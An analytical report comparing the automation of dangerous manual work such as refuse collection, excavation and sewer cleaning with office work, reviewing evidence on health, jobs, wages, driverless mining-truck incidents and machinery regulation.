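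People may also have applied less because they found it easier to stay in work, not because they were healthier. Altindag and colleagues cannot separate these explanations. Employment did not fall in the exposed zones over the whole period, and it rose among people aged 55 to 64, the age group whose applications fell most. Women of that age had the largest drop, about 17 per 100,000. The idea that robots spared workers heavy lifting in car plants does not easily explain this, because most workers there are men.

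The result also depends on the years chosen. Robots did not clearly reduce applications in periods ending in 2013, but the estimates show a fall for every period ending in 2015 or later. Bodies wear out slowly, so the effect could plausibly take years to appear, but the later fall could also reflect car towns recovering from the recession. Altindag and colleagues tested the second explanation by adjusting for changes in car-industry employment, and the estimate hardly changed.

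The concentration of robots in car making is a harder problem to fix. That industry took 81% of new US robots between 2004 and 2016, so the estimate is about as informative as if the data covered only two industries instead of 19. Altindag and colleagues accept that the real uncertainty may be larger than they reported. They got a similar result with a different measure, the share of workers in routine jobs. But routine jobs include clerical work, so that result does not show that the benefit comes from automating physical work.

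A drop in total applications can also hide harm to some people. Altindag and colleagues cite Di Giacomo and Lerch (2026), who found that some workers displaced by robots ended up on disability benefits.

### Sick leave, overdoses and stress

The clearest contrary evidence about physical health comes from Norwegian manufacturing. Altindag and colleagues report that Janis Umblijs and Kjersti Misje Østbakken (2025) found that robots there increased doctor-certified sick leave. Muscle and joint problems rose mainly among manual workers in routine jobs, and injuries rose among maintenance technicians.

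The muscle and joint problems are surprising because robots should prevent them. One explanation is that a robot takes over the lifting but leaves a person to feed it parts, repeating one small movement at the machine's speed. The injuries among technicians are less surprising because, like the mechanic killed by the arm of a recycling truck in California, technicians work on machines with the guards open or the power on. Norway also has strong worker protections, so its results do not fit the European finding that robots improve safety in such countries.

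In the United States, robots seem to harm some people who don't work with them. Rourke O'Brien and colleagues (2022) found more overdose deaths in areas with more robots. Gihleb and colleagues found that deaths from drug and alcohol abuse rose by about 3% with the increase in robots from 2005 to 2011. They also found more reported days of poor mental health, but no clear effect on suicides. They suspect that fear of losing work is the cause, since US areas with more robots also lost jobs and wages.

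Ang and colleagues found that hospital stays for mental disorders and substance abuse fell overall where exposure to robots rose. But the benefits went mainly to young workers, while middle-aged people had more stays for conditions linked to despair.

Gihleb and colleagues found no clear effect on mental health in Germany, where growth in service jobs made up for the factory jobs lost. The harm may therefore depend more on what happens to displaced workers than on the robots. This harm still has to count against a machine's benefits, and most of it doesn't appear in workplace death statistics.

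*Pain or Anxiety?* (Liu, Luo and Seamans, 2023) found better physical health but more mental stress where Chinese workers were more exposed to robots. In surveys of factory workers, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure reduced the chance of a recent illness or injury by about 0.75 percentage points, from an average of 9.6%. Workers also reported less coughing, fewer rashes and less muscle pain, though the effect on muscle pain disappeared when the researchers used Japanese robots as the stand-in. In a separate survey, mental stress was higher where exposure was higher, especially among older workers.

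Findings about who benefits are less reliable. Liu and colleagues found a clear physical benefit only for workers under 42. Luo and colleagues used fewer years of the same health survey and found that older workers benefited most. Because these results conflict, neither is a sound basis for a policy for older refuse collectors.

### Warehouses and the pace of work

Warehouses are a useful test for the proposal, because they involve a lot of lifting and because people often work beside the machines instead of behind a fence. Robots there can bring shelves to a worker who used to walk between them. This saves walking, but the worker may then have to pick items much faster:

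Injuries per hour = injuries per item × items per hour

If the robots halve the risk of handling each item but the pace rises from 100 items an hour to 300, injuries per hour rise by 50%. If the pace rises only to 150, injuries fall by 25%. The same robots can therefore make a warehouse safer or more dangerous, depending on the targets managers set.

The research on robot exposure cannot show which outcome is more common. Its data come from the International Federation of Robotics, whose definition of an industrial robot excludes automated storage systems. Gihleb and colleagues' estimates for transport and for retail and wholesale trade were close to zero but too imprecise to rule out either a benefit or a harm.

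There is some reason to take the danger seriously. De Simone and colleagues suggest that robots may raise the pace of work in low-tech industries. The Amazon warehouse worker in O'Connor's book described having to move with the robot. Refuse collection could have the same problem, since Seymour's side loaders worked at a rapid pace.

### From factories to streets and building sites

The factory evidence applies best to strain from repeated lifting. A robot that lifts car doors and a tipper that lifts bins both spare workers a movement that hurts backs and shoulders. Shoulder injuries in Syracuse fell after the city introduced tippers, which fits the factory results, even though a tipper is not a robot by the federation's definition.

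This evidence applies much less well to deaths and serious accidents. A welding robot in a car plant stays in one place, usually inside a fence, and repeats the same task on parts that arrive in the same position. Gihleb and colleagues note that many industrial robots cannot detect people nearby, which is why the fence matters. A city cannot fence off every street on a collection round, and Bedrock's excavators work without a physical barrier around them.

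*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in US employers' reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them and mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 and mostly broke legs and feet. In South Korea, 355 of the 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019 happened in manufacturing, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. Few machines in either count were as heavy as a refuse truck or an excavator.

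The exposure studies provide almost no evidence about construction. Gihleb and colleagues estimated an effect, but the uncertainty ranged from about 21 fewer injuries per 100 workers to 19 more, in an industry that averaged six per 100. The Chinese research treats cities with many construction workers as having low exposure, so these cities are part of the comparison group. De Simone's (2026) review of research on automation and workers' health also lists too little attention to differences between industries among the field's main gaps.

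These results modestly support the weak form of the proposal because they show that machines can reduce injuries across a whole industry. They do not support the strong form, since none of the studies tested the effect of holding back office software.

### A study that would fill the gap

Several cities that already plan to buy side loaders could draw lots to decide which depots get them first. Some of the waiting depots could get a cheaper measure, such as tippers and collision warnings. Researchers would then follow everyone who worked at the depots at the start, including people who later moved to a landfill, took another job or stopped working. They would link these workers to compensation, hospital and disability records, and also count injuries to mechanics and passers-by. They would record bins emptied per hour to see whether a faster pace was cancelling the benefit.

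The trial would need only about 1,400 workers, split into two groups and followed for five years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in injuries. That is about 3,500 years of work per group, based on the 2025 rate of 4.2 injuries per 100 workers in US waste collection. The trial would need more workers if injury rates differed a lot between depots, and a third group would add another 700.

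Deaths are too rare for this approach. At the average US rate for 2020 to 2024, testing even a machine that halved the risk would take about 294,000 years of work, equal to three years of work by every refuse collector in the country. Researchers would have to use near misses instead and check whether they predict serious accidents.

In earthmoving, contractors with several similar sites could draw lots in the same way to decide which sites get driverless excavators. The researchers would record injuries and near misses separately for operators, people on foot and people in trenches, because combined figures could improve when operators became safer even if pipe layers were in as much danger as before. They would calculate rates by the amount of earth moved as well as by hours worked.

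## Who gains and who loses under each order

The order in which work is automated partly determines who loses from the change. Automating refuse collection may spare workers the danger of riding on the back of a truck but also eliminate their jobs, while office software mostly threatens the jobs of people whose work was never dangerous.

### Who does the work now

Some manual jobs pay more than some office jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put 2024 median pay at about $58,000 a year for construction equipment operators and $48,000 for refuse collectors, but $43,000 for customer service representatives, whose work is highly exposed to AI. Collectors need no formal qualifications, and the other two jobs usually require a high school diploma.

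Nearly all refuse collectors and operators are men, and Black and Hispanic workers hold a larger share of refuse jobs than of US jobs overall. About two thirds of customer service representatives are women, and they are younger than the average worker. About 38% of local government workers belonged to a union in 2024, compared with 10% in construction and 6% in the private sector. A collector who works for a city is therefore much more likely to be in a union than a collector at a private waste company or a call centre worker.

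The two orders also affect very different numbers of people. Manning and Aguirre, in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, rated 356 US occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with an above-average ability to cope. But 6.1 million people, about 40 times the number of refuse collectors in the country, were in highly exposed occupations with a low ability to cope. These ratings are predictions based on workers' characteristics, not a record of what happened to people who lost their jobs.

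| | Refuse collection and digging first | Office work first |
|---|---|---|
| Who may lose work | Loaders, drivers and equipment operators | Clerks, customer service staff and new graduates |
| Who may get a better or cheaper service | Households, builders and people near the machines | Businesses and people who buy software, advice or paperwork |
| Who owns the machines | Cities, waste companies and contractors | Mostly AI companies and data centre owners, who charge for access |

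Who keeps the savings depends partly on who owns the service. A city that runs its own side-loading garbage trucks can lower its fees or spend the money on something else. A private company with a fixed-price contract keeps the savings until the contract comes up for renewal, and perhaps afterwards if it has few competitors. San Francisco's garbage collectors would have kept the savings themselves when they owned their company. With office AI, employers save on labour but pay the AI company for every use, so some of the gain goes to that company's shareholders.

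### What robots did to jobs and wages

The best evidence on manual jobs comes from industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compared US local labour markets from 1990 to 2007. One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and reduced wages by 0.77%, relative to an area with no exposure to robots.

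The national loss was smaller because people elsewhere benefited from cheaper goods and higher profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it at 0.2 percentage points of employment, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and 0.42% of wages. These figures depend on a model of trade between areas, so they are less certain than the local ones.

Most of the jobs lost to robots were routine manual jobs in manufacturing, but construction, shops and personal services lost jobs too, because factory workers had less money to spend locally.

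Later US data look better for workers. ITIF (2023), a think tank that generally favours new technology, summarizes research by John Chung and Yong Suk Lee, who found that between 2005 and 2016 robots at first reduced jobs and wages but later increased them, with each new robot adding 13 to 16 jobs. That number seems too high, because the car industry was recovering from the 2009 recession and towns with many robots would have gained jobs anyway. Still, Altindag and colleagues found the same pattern of early losses and later gains, so the estimates for 1990 to 2007 are not a reliable guide to other periods.

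In Germany, robots changed the kind of work people did more than the amount. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) followed 402 local areas from 1994 to 2014. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but services added about two jobs per robot. The services estimate is imprecise, though total employment showed no sign of falling.

Outcomes for individual workers varied widely around the averages. Those who stayed at their plant often moved into new tasks and earned more, while those who had to leave their employer or industry lost earnings and did not easily recover. Manufacturing losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions. A city that moves its loaders to other crews, as Seymour did, acts like the German plants that kept their workers, but a private waste company that loses a contract may have no other jobs for its loaders.

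### What happens to displaced workers

*Robots and Non-Participation*, by Di Giacomo and Lerch, estimates that each additional US robot pushed four people out of the labour force between 1993 and 2014. The effect was largest among workers with little education. Younger people often went back to education, while older ones retired early or claimed disability insurance. The number is uncertain, because an earlier working paper by Lerch estimated only two people per robot, but both papers describe the same routes out of work.

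People who keep their jobs can lose out too. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) used more than 18 million US résumés to trace moves between jobs from 2000 to 2017, and combined these with local wages to estimate what a worker in each occupation could expect to earn over a lifetime. One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced these expected earnings by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Lower wages explained two thirds of the loss. The rest came from fewer moves into better-paid occupations, such as from the production line into management.

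Workers with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most. The résumés came from job boards, where refuse collectors are probably scarce, but the mechanism could apply to them too. A loader can learn the route and become a driver. If a city stops employing loaders, they lose that chance of promotion, and the city has to find new drivers elsewhere.

Petrova and colleagues also warn against preserving jobs that lead nowhere, such as a human attendant in a self-driving taxi. A city would have the same problem if it kept a loader on a driverless truck to protect employment when the loader had no real work to do.

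Office workers may recover from job loss more easily, at least if they are young and educated. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists used four decades of data on individuals to study people whose jobs technology had eliminated. The damage could last for years, but recent graduates seemed best equipped to cope. This is a problem for the strong form of the proposal, because if the aim is to protect the people who would suffer most from losing a job, many manual workers need that protection more than graduates do.

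### Young office workers since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence that office workers are already losing jobs to AI concerns people in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the US payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, then compares employment since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

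Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 jobs in each group at the start, there were now 89 and 110:

1 − 89 ÷ 110 = 19%

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by 4%. Companies were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers fell behind in jobs where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them, but not in jobs where people used it to help with tasks.

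In a sample going back to 2018, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. But exposed occupations also employ more graduates, who may have had a bad few years for other reasons. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of workers with degrees, the gap halved to 9 points and was no longer clearly different from zero. This adjustment could hide a real effect of AI, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. The two groups of occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the fall.

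Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the pattern in public data. In employers' records up to the end of 2025, young people's employment in exposed industries fell by about 16% relative to other industries and to older workers. A household survey running to September 2026 showed a fall of about 12%, but combining the survey data differently gave an estimate of only 2%, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

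They made the same comparison for the years around the 2001 and 2008 recessions, long before chatbots, and found relative falls of about 15% and 18%. In those recessions, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, which did not clearly happen this time. That makes the recent fall look less like an ordinary downturn, but it doesn't show that AI was responsible.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and customer support staff, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Chatbot use had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

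Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. If chatbots were replacing young workers, the workplaces using them should have reduced their employment of young people more. This is a better test than comparing occupations, because the researchers knew who had adopted the technology.

However, the Danish data end in December 2024, before AI could do software tasks that take a skilled person a day. An employer might also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to replace them soon, whether or not it encourages staff to use chatbots. The finding is convincing for the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 but is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

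Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale also found that the mix of US occupations stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. But the mix can stay stable even if employers hire fewer young workers, who made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers’ careers early* reports research by Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College, which found that people over 55 in exposed occupations have been leaving work more often since ChatGPT appeared, and ending up unemployed rather than retired. This is hard to reconcile with the ADP payroll data, where departures fell in every age group. The difference may be because the ADP sample includes only companies that stayed in it throughout, so it misses people whose employer closed.

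AI probably explains part of the fall in hiring of young office workers, but nobody has established how much. Other machines have had similar effects. Robots in Germany mainly kept young people from entering manufacturing, and Seymour reduced its refuse crews partly through retirements. Because jobs can disappear without layoffs, a count of layoffs can miss people who lose out, such as a 19-year-old without qualifications who would have become a loader or a graduate who would have become a junior programmer.

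### Extra pay for danger

If employers pay refuse collectors a wage premium for risk, a safer truck may eventually cost the collectors that extra pay. They die at a rate of about 32 per 100,000, which is 29 above the rate for all workers. Suppose employers have to pay each collector $100 more a year for every additional death per 100,000 workers. The premium is then:

29 × $100 = $2,900 a year

If a machine removes all the additional danger and employers stop paying the premium for it, how much each collector gains or loses depends on how much they minded the risk. The table shows this in dollars per year.

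| Collector | Value of the safer job | Pay lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds the risk as much as the premium implies | $2,900 | $2,900 | $0 |
| Minds it less | $1,000 | $2,900 | −$1,900 |
| Had few alternatives and never received a premium | $2,900 | $0 | +$2,900 |

Collectors with few alternatives gain the most from the machine, provided they keep their jobs.

Actual pay does not show how large the premium is. Collectors earn about $5,000 more than customer service representatives, which is enough to include a premium of $2,900, but the difference could also reflect heavy lifting, early starts or union bargaining. Equipment operators earn $10,000 more than collectors even though their death rate is about a third as high, presumably because their skills take longer to learn.

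Some evidence suggests that workers with few choices get neither higher pay nor safer work. National Affairs lists a 2025 working paper by Jisung Park, Paul Stainier and Anna Stansbury titled *Better Labor Market Options Reduce Workplace Injuries*. Wages also rise when workers have better jobs to go to, apparently because employers who fear losing people have to offer both pay and safety. A collector with no other offers can face both low pay and high risk, and a new employer in town might improve safety as much as a new truck would.

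### Are there too few operators?

Contractors often say they need driverless excavators because they cannot find enough operators. If so, the machines would fill vacancies rather than take anyone's job. Critics reply that people would apply if the work paid better or was less unpleasant.

When employers compete for scarce workers, pay should rise faster than in other jobs. Median pay for US construction equipment operators rose 21% between 2019 and 2024, from about $48,000 to $58,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Pay for all US workers rose 24% and prices rose about 23%, so operators were no better off, which does not suggest a severe national shortage. Low-paid workers had unusually large raises in those years, so comparing operators with all workers understates the evidence for a shortage a little. Operators may also still be scarce in places with several huge projects at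 once.

Vacancies and retirements give limited support to the contractors' argument. The bureau expects more than 40,000 openings a year for construction equipment operators in the decade to 2034, most of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. But every large occupation has to replace workers who leave, and the median age in construction is about 42, roughly the same as in the whole workforce. Vacancies across US construction were also lower in 2025 than in 2022 and 2023.

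Working conditions matter too. According to Sundt, the best operators did not want the monotonous digging at Phoenix. A contractor could pay more for that work, rotate people through it or buy a machine. Buying a machine is a good option here because it may leave operators the more skilled work.

Raising pay may itself encourage automation. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares similar manufacturers on either side of state borders. A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to its average level, which would be a rise from 5% of plants to about 5.4%, for example. So critics who want higher pay instead of machines may get slightly more machines too, though most operators earn far more than the minimum wage.

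The shortage argument is even weaker for side loaders. Cities that introduced them cut positions or moved people to other work, which they would not have needed to do if those positions had been vacant.

### Waste pickers

In poorer countries, over 75% of waste workers are informal, with no employment contract or basic social protection, according to research that Nakajima and colleagues cite. Many are waste pickers, who collect bottles, metal and paper from streets and dumps and sell them. They are often migrants from the countryside or belong to minorities. Men tend to collect more valuable materials, such as metal, while women more often collect paper and glass.

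Waste picking is dangerous, and the public mistreats the people who do it. In a study of waste pickers in Bogotá, Colombia, and Durban, South Africa, 80% reported repeated harassment. By the proposal's criteria, waste picking should be among the first jobs to automate.

Waste pickers earn their living by selling what they collect rather than from a wage. When a city brings in closed trucks and a mechanized sorting plant, whoever runs the plant gets the bottles. The pickers lose their income without being dismissed, so they get no notice or severance pay and have no employer to bargain with. They could be much worse off even though their injuries from the work would fall to zero.

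Whether automation helps waste pickers depends almost entirely on who has the right to the waste. A city can improve their work without taking the waste from them. In 2013, Bogotá began paying waste pickers for the recyclable material they collect, in addition to what they earn by selling it. If a pickers' cooperative owned a sorting machine, its members could also avoid handling needles and broken glass while keeping the income.

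### Sewer cleaners in India

Sewer cleaning in India is a stronger case for replacing people. Workers climb into sewers and septic tanks to clear blockages, and gases such as hydrogen sulphide can kill them within minutes. The Indian government recorded 377 deaths from this work between 2019 and 2023, and the true number is probably higher because contractors have reason to hide deaths. A 2013 law bans sending people in without protective equipment, but employers still do it.

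Caste largely determines who goes down into the sewers. When the Indian government profiled about 38,000 sewer and septic tank workers, 92% came from officially disadvantaged groups, and 69% were Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. Nakajima and colleagues report that Dalits are also more likely than others to collect waste. Employers have little reason to pay more for dangerous work when people inherit the job and other employers turn them away.

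The Indian company Genrobotics makes Bandicoot, a machine that clears sewers from the street. It lowers a robotic arm through the manhole, and an operator watching through cameras scoops out the blockage by remote control. This needs little AI, and simpler suction and water-jet trucks can also clear many sewers. The worker keeps the job without being exposed to sewer gas, which makes this case much easier than refuse collection.

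Sewer-cleaning machines do not end caste discrimination. If Dalits operate them, they are safe but still doing work that others refuse. If a contractor hires somebody else because the job is now clean and technical, the people who did the dangerous work for years lose their living. India's NAMASTE programme tries to avoid this by training sewer workers and subsidizing loans so that they can buy the machines themselves.

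## New dangers from driverless heavy machines, and the rules for them

A remote-controlled arm that fails in a sewer is unlikely to hurt anyone, because the workers are on the street. A driverless excavator may weigh 30 tons and have people working around it, so one wrong movement can kill someone. Supporters of the proposal have to subtract such deaths from the number of lives the machines save.

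People can often correct a mistake in office software before it does harm, but one program may serve millions of people. If a tax program with 10 million users misapplied a rule that affects one user in a thousand, it would produce 10,000 wrong returns, whereas an excavator's bucket reaches only the people around it. Some office errors also do harm before anyone notices, such as when software wrongly stops a disability payment. So neither kind of work is safer to automate in every respect. A fleet of heavy machines running the same software combines both dangers, because an error could injure someone before anyone can correct it and could be repeated across the fleet.

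### How a driverless machine can hurt someone

The best evidence comes from mines, where driverless trucks have hauled rock for years. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reviews 53 short accounts of incidents with these trucks that mines reported to the Western Australian regulator between January 2010 and May 2021.

A machine may fail to detect a person. Dust scatters the lidar's light and blurs the camera image, and a heap of soil can hide someone from both sensors. A driverless drilling rig at one open pit hit a parked light vehicle, and the published account does not explain why the rig failed to avoid it.

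Reliable detection brings a different danger, because people come to count on it. The driver of another light vehicle failed to give way at a junction and passed within 10 metres of a driverless truck. The truck braked in time, but it might not have done so on a wet road. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop.

Ten of the 53 incidents involved trucks losing their grip on wet roads. Some happened after rain, and others after water carts had sprayed the road to keep dust down. One truck slid on a ramp, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side. Nobody was in the cab, so automation may have prevented an injury. But a controller in a distant office cannot feel that a road is slippery and depends on people in the pit to report it. Driverless excavators have a similar problem at the edge of a trench, where an operator in the cab may feel the ground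 start to give way.

When a driverless truck loses communications, it normally stops and somebody has to go and recover it, which can be dangerous. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes an incident in which two trucks stopped after a trailer providing wireless coverage failed. Two workers went to drive them away by hand. The trucks still had communications and had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs. When somebody switched off the last of those vehicles, the trucks sounded their horns and drove forward. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other stepped out of the way. The trucks had not detected that anyone was about to board.

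Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that every part of the system had worked as designed. The workers did not realize that the trucks were only pausing and missed the lights that indicated this. An engineer who checked each component for faults would not have found the problem.

A machine can also be dangerous when it works correctly but its map is wrong. In another incident, a driverless drilling rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working, because the boundary in its control system was incorrect. Workers noticed and called the control room, and the rig stopped about 15 metres from a drill with a person on board. Bedrock's excavators also use virtual boundaries, which are accurate only if the data someone enters is accurate.

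Remote supervisors can have too much to do. One controller at an Australian mine described planning the work of 25 trucks on average and called it "relentless". A researcher who visited several control rooms found controllers going up to six hours without a break, and sometimes a whole shift. Suppose each truck needs help once every two hours and each call takes five minutes:

25 trucks × 0.5 calls an hour × 5 minutes = 62.5 minutes of work an hour

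The controller would fall behind even if nothing unusual happened. With ten trucks, the calls would take 25 minutes an hour. An employer saves more labour by giving each supervisor more machines, so cutting costs conflicts directly with safety.

An attacker could also target the control link. Jamming the signal would normally make the machine stop, but sending false commands might make it move. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues include a security breach in their list of credible failures, though they describe no actual case.

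A faulty update can reach a whole fleet overnight. Mines put considerable effort into testing new software before they install it, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed. Suppose an update causes one dangerous fault per 10,000 hours of work. A thousand machines working ten hours a day would have the first fault after about a day. A trial on ten machines would put far fewer people at risk, but the first fault would take about 100 days to appear, so a week-long trial would probably miss it.

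### The record of driverless haul trucks

Driverless haul trucks started regular commercial work in 2008, at a copper mine in Chile. By 2022 there were 1,070 worldwide, 706 of them in Australia. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 in July 2026, though this includes trucks that are ready for autonomy but may still have drivers. About two thirds of them, 3,843, were in China. Mining Technology reported 562 there in July 2024 and 2,090 a year later. The published incidents come mostly from Australia, so they provide little evidence about safety in China.

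Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe no deaths, but the 53 accounts are summaries the regulator issued to warn the industry, not a complete count of accidents worldwide.

The most common incident was a human-driven vehicle getting into the path of a driverless truck, which happened 18 times and led to seven collisions. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes one of the collisions. During a night shift, a controller directed a truck to turn at a junction that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way, and the truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time. The water cart's driver had a screen showing the truck's planned path but was not fully aware of that path, and suffered minor injuries.

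People in nearby machines are at risk too. International Coal News' *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision* reports that a semi-autonomous bulldozer at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales hit an excavator and trapped its driver, who was unhurt.

Whether driverless trucks have made mines safer depends on the measure used. The mining company BHP said, based on its own figures, that potentially fatal near misses fell by 90% where it automated trucks at its Jimblebar and Newman mines, according to AMSJ's *Employer rolls out driverless trucks to ‘eliminate’ fatalities*. Rio Tinto, also using its own figures, has reported a similar difference in near-collisions between its driverless and human-driven sites.

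Independent evidence shows a smaller benefit. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) covers 998 incidents at one Western Australian mine. Human-driven trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks 866, only 11% lower. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study as showing that the overall incident rate at Jimblebar fell by more than 90% over four years. Both figures could be right if incidents fell sharply for both kinds of truck, but in that case automation cannot explain most of the fall.

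BHP's figure could also be right, because it covers only near misses that might have killed someone. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* describes a collision at 27 and 14 km/h in which no workers were present to be hurt. Removing drivers means that many collisions injure no one, even if it does not make collisions much rarer. This benefits drivers but does not protect people outside the trucks.

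Closed sites explain much of the good record. A mine controls who enters, and human-driven vehicles in the driverless zone broadcast their position so that the driverless trucks can keep clear of the space around them. Comparing driverless and human-driven trucks at the same mine is still reasonably fair, since both benefit from the controlled roads. The comparison does not carry over to city streets, where a driverless refuse truck would have to avoid pedestrians, including children, who carry no transmitters.

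Construction sites are somewhere in between. Bedrock's technology chief told Oitzman that water trucks drive up to the company's excavators, which have to react. Several of the mine incidents involved water carts, even though the carts had position-sharing equipment on board.

### Why a few years without a death prove little

Suppose a machine kills people at a constant average rate of r deaths per hour, and each death is independent of the others. The chance of no deaths in N hours is then:

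e^(−rN)

This chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3. So if a machine has worked for N hours without killing anyone, the upper 95% limit on its death rate is:

r = 3 ÷ N

If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

The table converts several amounts of experience into deaths per 200 million hours, the official US measure, and compares them with the 2024 rate of 11.7 for construction equipment operators.

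| Hours without a death | Upper limit on deaths per 200 million hours | Compared with human operators' rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 5,100 times |
| 50,000 | 12,000 | 1,000 times |
| 1 million | 600 | 51 times |
| 51 million | 11.7 | Equal |

Bedrock's excavators could plausibly have worked 50,000 hours in the field. Even if they caused no deaths in that time, that would not rule out their being 1,000 times as deadly as the operator's job. They are very unlikely to be that dangerous, but the evidence for this has to come from their design and testing.

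The comparison is also rough because the official rate counts operators who died, whereas a driverless excavator endangers the people around it. A better benchmark would be all the deaths human-operated excavators cause per hour of work.

Human supervisors may also have prevented accidents during Bedrock's year of testing before the August launch. Oitzman does not say how many hours the machines ran without an operator. Ten excavators working 72 hours a week from late August to early December would have run for a total of about 10,000 hours.

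A fleet of 1,000 excavators, each working 3,000 hours a year, would take 17 years to reach 51 million hours. The software would change many times in those years, and each major change would make the earlier hours less relevant, as would moving from open ground to crowded trenches.

Mines could produce better statistics. If all 5,684 trucks in GlobalData's count ran without drivers for 6,000 hours a year, they would accumulate 51 million hours in about 18 months. A complete international count of hours and deaths would therefore be very useful, if mines in China took part.

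For excavators, less serious incidents are a more useful measure of safety. At the driverless trucks' rate of 866 per million hours, 50,000 hours of operation would produce about 43 incidents, enough to tell whether a new version had doubled the rate. Companies would have to agree on what counts as an incident and let someone independent check the logs.

### The rules in force and the rules to come

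The main international standard is ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019). It sets safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous machines, including their software and the systems around them. ISO confirmed in 2024 that the standard is still current. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think that it and similar guidance don't adequately cover how people and machines work together, which was the problem in many of the mine incidents.

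Western Australia has a code of practice for driverless mining. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2025) explains that inspectors may refer to an approved code when they order a mine to improve or stop work. After the Jimblebar collision, Mining Technology noted that the 2015 code had no specific advice about heavy rain.

A more detailed European Union law, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a driverless mobile machine to work in an enclosed, protected zone, to detect people and obstacles nearby, or to do both if the risks require it (Council of the European Union, 2023). A virtual boundary that keeps the machine in but does not keep people out would probably not count as an enclosed zone, so an excavator like Bedrock's would need to rely on detection. Enclosure alone would not have protected the two workers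 boarding the trucks, because their job was inside the zone.

The regulation also requires a remote supervisor to have a complete and accurate view of the machine's work, and the machine must not run unless the supervision system is active. But that provision doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, which is sensible given how busy controllers can be.

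An EU law that took effect in July 2026 moves the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in machines into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects people as an example of such a system. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the requirements, which include risk management and the reporting of serious incidents, according to the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). The general safety rules will therefore apply to driverless machines about 18 months before the AI-specific ones.

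CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint position from several industry groups, asks for manufacturers to be given more time to meet the provisions. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, industry representatives want the date moved to 11 December 2027 to match another EU cybersecurity law. They have a practical argument, because the technical standard they need was late. But a delay would also give manufacturers almost 11 more months when they could sell connected machines that don't meet the provisions.

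US construction rules were written for machines with operators. OSHA's *Motor Vehicles, Mechanized Equipment, and Marine Operations* (29 C.F.R. Subpart O) requires a horn or similar device at the operator's station, and a reversing alarm or an observer when the view to the rear is blocked. None of its section titles mentions driverless machines.

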